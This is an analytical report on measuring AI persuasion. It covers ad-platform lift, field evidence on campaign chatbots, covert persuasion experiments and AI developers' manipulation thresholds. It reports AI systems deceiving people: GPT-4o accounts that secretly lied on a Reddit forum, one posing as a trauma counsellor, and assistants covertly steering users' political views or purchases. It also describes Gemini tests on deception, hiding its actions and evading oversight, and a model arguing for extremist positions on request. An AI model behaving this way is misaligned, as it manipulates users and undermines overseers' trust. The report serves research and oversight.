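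The closest available measure of how often scams succeed is the rate of fraud per payment. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* covers payments that British customers make directly from their bank accounts through other companies' apps and websites. Firms told Open Banking Limited that fraud was growing broadly in line with the number of payments. The average loss per case fell to £676 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures show no sign that scammers have suddenly become more convincing, but the rate per payment can stay flat while scammers deceive a larger share of the people they contact, if they contact fewer people or banks block more fraudulent payments.

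A better substitute, which banks could publish using only their own records, is the share of customers who go ahead with a payment after the bank warns them that it looks like a scam. These customers are already close to paying, so the share would depend much less on how many messages criminals send. If the share rose while the warnings and the rules for showing them stayed the same, scammers would probably have become better at preparing victims to ignore their bank.

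Universities and employers that run phishing exercises could provide an even earlier signal, long before criminals' use of new AI models shows up in national losses. Each year they could randomly assign staff to receive an old generic email, a new email personalised by a leading AI model or a new email personalised by a person. The old email would show whether staff had become more careful. Suppose its click rate stayed near 4% while the rate for AI emails rose from 10% to 35%, well above the 24% for emails personalised by people in 2026. Sending more messages couldn't explain that increase.

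## Advertising returns as a measure of prediction and influence

Advertising platforms can calculate conversion rates every day because they record how many people saw each advert and how many of them went on to buy, numbers that fraud reports lack. But a platform can get a high conversion rate without changing what anyone does, by showing adverts to people who were already going to buy.

### How an advertising system chooses

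Whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, many advertisers compete for the next space on the screen. Meta, which owns both, runs an instant auction and shows the advert with the highest score:

score = predicted probability of the action × advertiser's bid + quality

The action is whatever the advertiser wants, such as a click, an app download or a purchase, and the bid is how much the advertiser will pay for it. The quality term favours adverts that people tend to like over ones they tend to hide or report. Here is an invented example:

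| Advert | Predicted probability | Bid | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | 0.5% | $20 | +$0.01 | $0.11 |
| Mobile game | 3% | $4 | −$0.02 | $0.10 |

The shoe advert wins. Suppose a better model uses the fact that this person bought running shoes last week and lowers the probability of another purchase to 0.1%. The shoe advert's score falls to $0.03, so the game advert appears instead. Over millions of such decisions, recorded conversions will rise even though nobody has rewritten an advert.

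Meta's largest model for these predictions is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. According to Meta, GEM learns from the content of adverts and from how people respond to adverts and ordinary posts. It can use thousands of past events for one person, along with facts such as age and location. GEM passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve particular parts of Facebook and Instagram.

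The auction score includes the chance that someone will buy after seeing the advert, but not the chance that they would buy without it.

### Conversions and incremental lift

An advert's effect on a person is the difference between their chance of buying if they see it and their chance if they don't. Incremental lift is the number of extra purchases an advert causes. To measure it, a platform can select people for an advert as usual, randomly withhold it from some of them, and compare how many in each group buy.

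Suppose a shop spends $10,000 on showing an advert to 100,000 people, first with an old prediction model and then with a new one. Each time, the platform withholds the advert from another 100,000 people whom the same model selected. (The figures are invented.)

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with the advert | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Purchases without the advert | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incremental lift | 200 | 100 |
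| Cost per recorded conversion | $8.33 | $4.76 |
| Cost per extra purchase | $50 | $100 |

Recorded conversions rose by 75%, but the advert caused half as many extra purchases. The new model selected people who were already close to buying, perhaps because they had left shoes in an online basket. Lift, the extra purchases as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway, fell from 20% to 5%.

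Better prediction can also increase lift, for example by helping a platform find keen runners who had never heard of the shop. So a rise in conversions is some evidence that a platform has become better at predicting people, but it doesn't show whether it has become better at influencing them.

### What Meta has disclosed

Meta credits GEM with a 5% increase in advert conversions on Instagram and a 3% increase on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. Later figures come from Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) and *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

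| Quarter | What changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | GEM | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% more on Facebook Feed |
| Q3 2025 | Lattice, extended to adverts for apps | Nearly 3% more conversions from those adverts |
| Q3 2025 | New ranking model, in testing | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram |
| Q1 2026 | Improvements to Lattice and GEM | Over 6% higher conversion rate for adverts meant to bring people to a web page |
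| Q1 2026 | Adaptive Ranking Model, extended to actions outside Meta's apps | 1.6% higher conversion rate across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram |
| Q2 2026 | Better models of users, combined with GEM | 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| Q2 2026 | Language models used to understand preferences, in pilots | 1% more conversions within apps on Instagram |

Lattice is a shared design that lets Meta replace many specialised models with fewer general ones. The Adaptive Ranking Model uses more computing power on a prediction when a conversion looks likely.

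The largest gain is the 15.7% rise in conversions in the second quarter of 2026. If the clicks and conversions cover the same adverts, conversions per click rose by about 7% (1.157 / 1.083 = 1.068), so more clicks alone don't explain Meta's gain. But the people who clicked may have been closer to buying.

These gains don't form a trend, because they cover different adverts, actions and parts of Meta's apps, and the company chooses which results to announce. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from better models rather than richer data. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that the system could now take into account more of each person's activity, so the extra data may explain some of it.

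Even so, Meta was still finding gains of several percent in a system it had been refining for years. That slightly favours the tractability hypothesis for prediction. The evidence would be stronger if Meta published how close its predictions were to the best achievable with the same data.

Meta gave one figure for lift on the July call, when it said that Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, saw a 13% incremental lift in purchases after switching from manual campaigns to Meta's automated tools. Meta didn't say whether this came from a randomised test, and one success story chosen for investors is weak evidence about advertisers in general.

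### Why revenue and prices are poor substitutes

Meta publishes its advertising revenue every quarter, along with the growth in impressions (the number of times it shows an advert) and in the average price per advert. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). All changes are measured against the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Impressions | Price per advert | Advertising revenue |
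|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +14% | +10% | +26% |
| Q1 2026 | +19% | +12% | +33% |
| Q2 2026 | +14% | +12% | +27% |
| Q3 2026 | +10% | +14% | +26% |

Meta's advertising revenue is impressions multiplied by price, so in the second quarter of 2026 it grew by about 28% (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28), or 27% before rounding. Impressions rise when Meta gains users, when people spend longer in its apps or when it fits in more adverts, none of which requires better predictions or more persuasive adverts.

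Prices are a little more informative, because advertisers bid more if adverts bring them more sales. But bids also depend on the economy and on how many other advertisers are competing. Meta attributed the 12% rise in its advert prices in the second quarter of 2026 partly to better-performing adverts and partly to a stronger economy and favourable exchange rates. According to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*, the economy also contributed to the 14% rise in the following quarter.

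The average price can also fail to reflect an improvement. When Meta shows more adverts in countries or apps where they are cheap, the average falls even if every advert works as well as before. If advertisers pay for recorded conversions without knowing how many were incremental, prices can rise while lift falls, as it did for the invented shoe shop.

### Why lift is hard to measure

Randomised tests of advertising are simple to design, but their results are often too imprecise to be useful. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao argued that people's spending varies so much that even tests with millions of people may not show whether a campaign made money.

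Suppose people spend an average of $5 at a shop during a campaign. Most spend nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation is $50. Adverts cost 10 cents per person, and the shop makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The campaign therefore breaks even if it raises sales by 20 cents per person. (These figures are also invented.)

With 1 million people in the advert group and 1 million in the control group, the 95% confidence interval extends this far either side of the estimate:

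1.96 × $50 × √(2 / 1,000,000) = $0.14

A campaign that exactly breaks even could easily produce a result anywhere from 6 to 34 cents per person, which would look like anything from a 70% loss to a 70% profit on what the shop spent on adverts.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. A campaign with a 10% return would raise sales by 22 cents, only 2 cents more than one that breaks even. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the shop would need 2 × (2.8 × 50 / 0.02)² = 98 million people in each group. A single shop can't overcome this problem, but a platform can by pooling tests from thousands of advertisers.

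Advertisers who can't run a test often compare people who saw an advert with similar people who didn't. *Close Enough?* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) tested this method against 663 large randomised experiments at Facebook. It estimated each advert's effect without using the random assignment, from the kind of data that platforms normally keep, and compared the estimates with the experimental results.

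One method, propensity score matching, estimates how likely each person was to see the advert, then compares people with similar chances who did and didn't see it. The other, double machine learning, predicts who will see the advert and who will buy, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are correlated. Neither method reliably reproduced the experimental results.

The two methods also gave different estimates. For actions at three stages on the way to a purchase, matching gave median lifts of 173%, 176% and 64%, while machine learning gave 83%, 58% and 24%. The machine-learning estimates were closer to the truth, but Gordon and colleagues still found large errors in them.

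Advertising platforms show adverts to people who look likely to respond. As the platforms' predictions improve, the people who see an advert will probably differ even more from those who don't. Comparisons of the two groups without random assignment could then become more misleading, and might show rising returns even if adverts had no more influence than before.

Past experiments may help where new ones are impractical. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) proposes using randomised tests of earlier campaigns to predict the lift of campaigns that had no test. This could make measurement much cheaper. But a new ranking model might change the relationship between recorded conversions and lift, so the platform would still have to run some new tests.

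### Adverts written by AI

Choosing who sees an advert is mainly a prediction problem, while writing a better advert is closer to persuasion. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train a model to write adverts. The model suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

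Meta trained its earlier models to imitate good examples. To train the new model, AdLlama, the researchers used old campaigns in which advertisers had tested several texts with everything else unchanged. They paired the texts and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click). They then trained AdLlama to write adverts that the reward model would score highly, with a penalty for length.

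For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1% to 13%, so its size is quite uncertain.

The trial doesn't show that AdLlama writes better adverts than people, because it compared AdLlama with another AI model and every advertiser could still use human-written text. Some of the extra clicks may also have come from quantity, as with the long lists of claims in political persuasion trials. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from.

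The outcome was also clicks, although most advertisers ultimately want sales. Jiang and colleagues chose clicks because purchases are much rarer and would have given far noisier results. A model trained on clicks could learn to write text that makes people curious without making them more likely to buy. Because the reward model scored text by its appeal to a whole audience, AdLlama's success is little evidence of whether AI can work out what will appeal to a particular person.

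Independent studies have found smaller effects. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants saw an AI-written and a human-written advert side by side and clicked on the one they preferred. The AI-written adverts got 51.14% of the clicks. This survey task didn't measure whether people would click on the adverts in ordinary life or buy anything.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared adverts made by people working with AI to adverts made by people working with each other. People's ratings of how likely they would be to click on an advert didn't predict how often others clicked on it in a real campaign. Overall, the adverts made with AI did no better on clicks or cost per click. Better text seems to have raised their click-through rate by about 1%, but differences in image quality had almost no effect.

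*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which appears to use the same campaigns, explains why the researchers didn't need to withhold the adverts from anyone. Each advert linked to a document through a unique address that nobody could have visited without the advert, so every visit was incremental. Purchases from a shop could have happened anyway, because customers can find the shop without an advert.

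Neither independent study measured purchases. The closest figure for AI-generated visuals comes from Meta, which said in April 2026 that, in tests, advertisers using its video generation tool had conversion rates more than 3% higher. Without a figure for lift, it's unclear how many of those conversions the videos caused.

### What would count as a real signal

The most convincing signal would be rising lift in randomised tests, with spending and personal data held constant. If an advertiser spends more, lift can rise just because more people see the advert. If the platform collects more data, the old model might have improved just as much as the new one when given that data.

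*Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) describes multi-cell tests, which advertisers use to compare campaigns that may reach different kinds of people. Each campaign has its own control group. The same design could compare an old prediction model with a new one, as in this invented example with 100,000 people in each group:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with the advert | 1,200 | 1,500 |
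| Purchases without the advert | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Incremental lift | 200 | 350 |

Recorded conversions rose by 25% here, but lift rose by 75%. If both models had the same budget, adverts and data, the new one must have been better at finding people whom the adverts would influence. Repeating the test every year against the same old model would show whether such gains continued. If they continued for many years, they would be much stronger evidence for the tractability hypothesis than Meta's disclosed conversion gains are.

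The platform could test whether AI was also writing more persuasive adverts by showing old and new versions to randomly chosen people. Any difference in lift then couldn't be due to its targeting.

This will matter more as AI systems start talking to customers. Meta said in July 2026 that more than a million businesses were using its AI agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. It also expects to charge for more of these services based on results. An agent can answer objections and suggest alternatives, so it has many more chances to influence a purchase than an advert. A business could measure that influence by randomly assigning customers to either the agent or an ordinary order form.

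Meta, Google and Amazon are best placed to publish a regular measure of lift, because they can run tests across thousands of advertisers and keep old models for comparison. They could report the median number of extra purchases per $1,000 spent by a fixed group of advertisers, without revealing any one company's results. Outside researchers could do the analysis if a platform gave them access, as Gordon and colleagues' work with Facebook experiments shows. But a platform would have good commercial reasons to keep the number private if its lift were far below its recorded conversions.

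## Whether the laboratory results appear in ordinary life

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. If this is right, campaigns and companies have strong reason to use it, and the effects should be visible outside the laboratory. Elections are a good place to look because campaigns spend heavily and the results are public.

### The missing effects

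Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in politics and on social media, and found none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. If the adverts had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

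Campaigns have also used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the trials tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that can hold thousands of these conversations a day. But Tadepalli notes that one campaign reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

The foreign influence operations described in OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT also had little reach. None of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

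The evidence about adverts is weak because no one knows how Republicans would have done without them. Adverts also can't answer objections, and in the largest trial, conversations with AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than single messages did (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The evidence about influence operations is old, since OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024. The texting campaign's reply rate is more informative because it shows where the campaign lost most of its audience.

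Tadepalli leaves out sales and fundraising, where Meta's conversion figures and the £1 donation trial don't settle the question either.

### Where current systems rank

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research group Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four tiers:

1. the median human
2. the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson selling
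3. the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy
4. genuinely superhuman persuasion

Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first and second tiers. The experiments alone would put it at or above the second, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening outside the laboratory.

The low ranking partly reflects a broad definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention, building relationships and spreading new ideologies. By that definition, a canvasser who convinces everyone they talk to is still a poor persuader if few people open the door. This seems a reasonable way to judge AI too, because replying to a text is a choice, and a system that could predict and influence choices far better than people can should eventually get more replies. But a reply rate of 1.7% doesn't by itself show that AI is bad at getting replies, because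 the campaign would also need to know how many voters reply to human texters.

Linch also describes a case where AI did better in the field than in a test. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. But when researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile for changing minds. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Most laboratory trials can't ethically allow such lying, so they may underestimate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. However, the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention.

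### The steps a trial skips

Simon argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Trials largely remove the problem of getting attention by paying people to take part. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), participants couldn't leave the page for the first 30 seconds.

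Outside a laboratory, most people invited to use a chatbot never start. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) emailed 4.97 million registered voters to invite them to join a paid study of a new chatbot. Only 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. Many of the others probably never read the email, but a campaign would face the same problem.

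People who do start a conversation can leave at any time, and they may distrust a campaign's chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a penalty for campaigns that use AI, although participants only imagined being contacted. Distrust still seems a weaker obstacle than inattention, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

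Finally, rival campaigns can win people back, and the effects of a conversation fade. The table follows a hypothetical campaign that texts a million voters. The first two rates come from the texting campaign above, with 15% as the middle of the range for long conversations. The share who change their vote (one in 25) and the share who stay persuaded for a month both come from the American voter study. The rate for rival messages is invented.

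| Step | Share who continue | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Have a long conversation | 15% | 2,550 |
| Change their voting intention | 4% | 102 |
| Stay persuaded for a month | one third | 34 |
| Resist rival messages | half | 17 |

If all million voters had talked to the chatbot, as participants did in a trial, 40,000 would have changed their voting intention. Few voters reply and keep talking, which reduces that number by a factor of almost 400. The effect also fades and faces competition, which reduces the number by a further factor of six. The calculation is rough, since voters who reply may be easier or harder to persuade than trial participants.

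No poll could detect a change of 17 votes in a million, or even 102. Tadepalli would therefore have found no late swing even if the chatbots were as persuasive as the trials suggest. The lack of a swing is good evidence that AI had little influence on the midterms through campaign texts, but almost no evidence about how well AI can persuade someone who is paying attention.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate that, with that cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the AI's messages costs very little, so most of the expense is presumably in finding people for it to talk to.

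### Persuasion by an assistant people already use

Velez and colleagues tested whether a company that runs a popular chatbot could secretly use it to change people's views. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

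| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero and about a tenth the size of the other. Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. But when they attributed the whole effect to the people who had received the arguments, it only doubled, to 0.068, so the remaining factor of about five must have another cause.

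A likely reason is that the covert arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Both models were capable of more, since they changed views on basic income by over half a standard deviation in a separate trial where people had been told to discuss it. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect. Users who gave the models more openings for arguments received more than twice as many, but their views changed no more, and the weekly surveys showed no clear build-up.

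Users also rated the covertly persuasive assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they didn't use it less during the study, when the researchers were paying them. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would presumably annoy more users. It would also be easier to catch, because outsiders can send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers have changed.

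The experiment may still understate the risk, because the researchers told the assistant to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and a company could train a model to persuade more skilfully. On the other hand, the policy they chose may have made persuasion easier, since few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money.

Even a small effect matters when it applies to everyone who uses a product. One percentage point is 10,000 people per million users, about a hundred times as many as the texting campaign persuaded, before accounting for fading and competition. The comparison favors the assistant, because basic income is an easier subject than a choice between parties and the one-point estimate could be due to chance. But it suggests that popular assistants are a more plausible route to large-scale influence than campaign chatbots.

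### When people ask for advice

People sometimes raise politics with an assistant themselves, which gives it a better chance to influence them. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users in its UK study had consulted AI on election topics. In an accompanying experiment, talking to AI and searching the web changed people's political knowledge almost equally. This result is reassuring about assistants that nobody has told to persuade, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer gave one a political goal.

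The 32% figure is compatible with usage records that show very few conversations about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. But one person may have dozens of conversations, so a large minority of users can consult AI about an election even when very few conversations concern it. If each conversation had a 0.51% chance of being about an election, someone with 65 conversations would have a 28% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9949^65).

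The share of conversations about the election also rose sharply as the vote approached, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that it was over 5% on Election Day. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. An assistant could have the most influence there, because voters often have no settled view and hear few competing arguments. Pollsters and journalists also give these contests little attention. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong.

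Shopping offers a clearer example of influence that wouldn't look like a campaign. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose products with the help of a chatbot that secretly promoted some of them, and 61.2% picked a promoted one. When the researchers labelled those products as sponsored and warned people in advance, 55.5% still did, a drop that could be due to chance. When they told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the figure fell to 40.7%. Some people would have picked a promoted product anyway, so these figures overstate the chatbot's influence. But they fit the basic income experiment, in which covert persuasion was also weaker than open persuasion.

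### Which observation would decide

Defenders of the trial results have two other explanations for the missing effects. Organisations may be slow to adopt AI, as many scam bosses have been, and campaigns were still experimenting with it in 2026. Covert use is also hard to detect, and the influence operations that OpenAI catches may be the clumsy ones. Both explanations are plausible, but unless someone tests them, defenders could use them indefinitely to explain away a lack of visible effects.

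A test of campaign chatbots should begin before anyone has agreed to talk. A campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from an AI or from a person, and record how many reply and how many keep talking. During the AI conversations, the campaign could randomly switch some to a neutral subject, then survey everyone's voting intentions. Detecting a 4-point effect would take about 2,450 long conversations in each of the two AI groups, which would mean sending roughly two million texts at the rates above.

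If the AI got more replies than people did and persuaded voters about as well as in the laboratory, slow adoption would better explain the missing effects. If it persuaded those who stayed but reply rates didn't improve over several generations of models, Simon would be right that attention is the limit. If it had little effect even on those who stayed, AI would be less persuasive with people who aren't paid to listen than the trials suggested.

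That experiment would miss the influence of assistants. To measure it, researchers could pick an obscure ballot measure on which two popular assistants give different advice, and randomly encourage voters to consult one or the other. If the two groups' reported votes differed by several points, that would show that assistants can change votes without a campaign or anything unusual in the national polls.

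## What AI developers track

AI companies can test a model before anyone else can use it, so their results could be among the earliest warnings that AI's influence over people is growing. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. They also publish a report, often called a model card or system card, on each major model.

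A company may publish evidence about a model's ability to influence people, its tendency to deceive them, or misuse that investigators found after its release. The company can report good news on one of these while another gets worse.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and published the current version, 3.1, in April 2026. The framework's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

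That definition is demanding because people's behaviour must change, not just what they say they believe, and the harm must exceed what would happen without generative AI. The manipulation level also covers only misuse, where a person uses the model to manipulate others. It doesn't address Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a system that exploits the blind spots of its own overseers. A separate part of the framework addresses that worry indirectly, by tracking whether models can get around basic oversight.

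Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and expects it may change substantially, because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

The company sets an alert threshold below the critical level, meant to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level and the company draws up a response, usually more safeguards. If the experts think the critical level is still distant, the company may raise the alert threshold instead.

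Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm. It has one for weapons and one for models that can evade oversight, but none for manipulation, so a model that made fraud moderately worse might never reach any formal level.

If a model reached the manipulation level, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body would have to approve that case before the model's release. To prevent theft of the model, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", a standard from the research organisation RAND with added protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It considered costlier security unwarranted because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

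This reasoning is fair for a flood of propaganda, which journalists and platforms can see, but weaker for persuasion that nobody notices. If an assistant covertly changed its users' views, as Velez and colleagues tried to get one to do, society could not defend itself until somebody found out.

Google DeepMind may also consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing a similar model adds less risk. This reasoning could justify many releases despite the risk of manipulation, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

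A member of the research organisation GovAI reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and welcomed the tracked levels, but criticised the lack of outside accountability. Google DeepMind promises to involve external experts "as needed" without specifying when, and doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

### What the Gemini results show

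In a November 2025 trial, Gemini 3 Pro did better on most measures than flashcards presenting common arguments, but Google DeepMind reported that the results were not close to the alert threshold.

The next result came three months later, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs, compared with material that involved no AI, was 3.6. This was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. An odds ratio of 3.6 is large. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading flashcards, it would mean that about 47% did so after talking to Gemini:

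0.20 / 0.80 × 3.6 = 0.90, and 0.90 / 1.90 = 47%

It's hard to tell from this figure whether Gemini had become more manipulative. Suppose one model has odds ratios of 3.6, 1.5 and 1.2 on three measures and its successor has 3.6, 3.0 and 2.5. The successor is clearly better at changing minds, but the maximum is 3.6 for both. The card also doesn't give the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether 3.6 was just below it or far below it.

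Gemini's odds ratios also varied widely between topics in the company's nine larger studies, so a threshold is meaningful only if the company keeps the topics and comparison material the same.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) stated that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any tracked or critical level. In October, the company published a much longer document for its next generation, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's assessment against the manipulation level takes up about eleven pages, compared with five for weapons and two for cyberattacks, and a separate part covers independent testing. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

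### Which models get a manipulation trial

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities, using facts such as the model's size and scores on general benchmarks. If it finds no important change, it may skip the full assessment.

General benchmarks may be a poor guide to when a new persuasion trial is needed. Post-training probably explains why two versions of GPT-4o differed so much in persuasiveness. A similar change to Gemini could make it much more persuasive while barely affecting its science or coding scores. Google DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, including automated ones. But automated tests can only count manipulative tactics, and in the company's studies, a large increase in such tactics barely raised Gemini's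 success at influencing people.

Developers could cheaply repeat a small human trial after every major round of post-training. The trial would miss small gains, but it should detect a jump large enough to matter.

The August statement appeared in the card for a set of audio models that translate and transcribe speech. The company relied on its assessments of the two text-based Gemini models in place of testing the audio models. That seems reasonable for a transcription tool, but it would be less convincing for a model that holds spoken conversations, because a friendly voice might persuade people in ways that a typed message can't.

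### Tendency to deceive and willingness to help

Google DeepMind uses its trials with people to judge whether a model has reached the manipulation level, and reports the model's tendency to deceive separately. Outside testers found deception in Gemini 3 Pro, and the company accepted that this could affect users in rare cases. It thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was bad at hiding its actions (it solved one of four test challenges) and at working out its own situation (three of eleven).

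Gemini 3.1 Pro soon weakened part of that reassurance by succeeding almost every time on three situational challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind judged that it was still below the alert threshold because its performance on the other challenges was uneven and it was no better at hiding its actions. But when tests find that a model deceives people and isn't yet good at hiding it, developers need to recheck that finding with every release.

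Whether a model will try to persuade people on request is a separate question. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers didn't need any tricks to get around its safeguards.

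This seems to contradict the results of tests that Google DeepMind commissioned, in which outside evaluators sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and rarely got an overtly harmful response. The two groups may have counted different things. The outside evaluators used a classifier that looked for overt harm, which might not flag a calm, well-argued message in favour of an extremist position. They also tested an earlier version of the model, though Google DeepMind considered it similar to the final one.

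Neither result measures how persuasive a model is, since a model can refuse every harmful request and still be an excellent persuader on permitted subjects, or never refuse and convince nobody. Refusals matter for misuse because they determine how much effort a propagandist needs to get the model's help.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion before Google DeepMind did. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company rated each model from low to critical in every category. It rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three.

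In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework and removed persuasion. The new version tracks only abilities whose risks meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the ability.
3. Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
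5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The best argument for the change rests on the last three criteria. Propaganda and fraud existed long before chatbots, and societies can often correct false beliefs. In the expert trials, most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. The highest estimate of American losses to online crime in 2025, $148 billion, covers every kind of scam, most of which may not have depended on AI. A framework meant for catastrophes could become less effective if it also covered harms that build up slowly and can be addressed by other policies.

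Even an opinion that fades can have permanent consequences if the person votes or empties a bank account first. The fourth criterion also includes cost. AI outdid professional canvassers in the donation trial, and it has made skilled persuasion far cheaper. Researchers have now run persuasion trials with tens of thousands of people, so it is no longer a good objection that persuasion is too hard to measure.

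Google DeepMind also observed that manipulation is slow, but treated this as a reason for moderate security. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, slowness is a reason not to track the ability at all, unless the harm can't be repaired.

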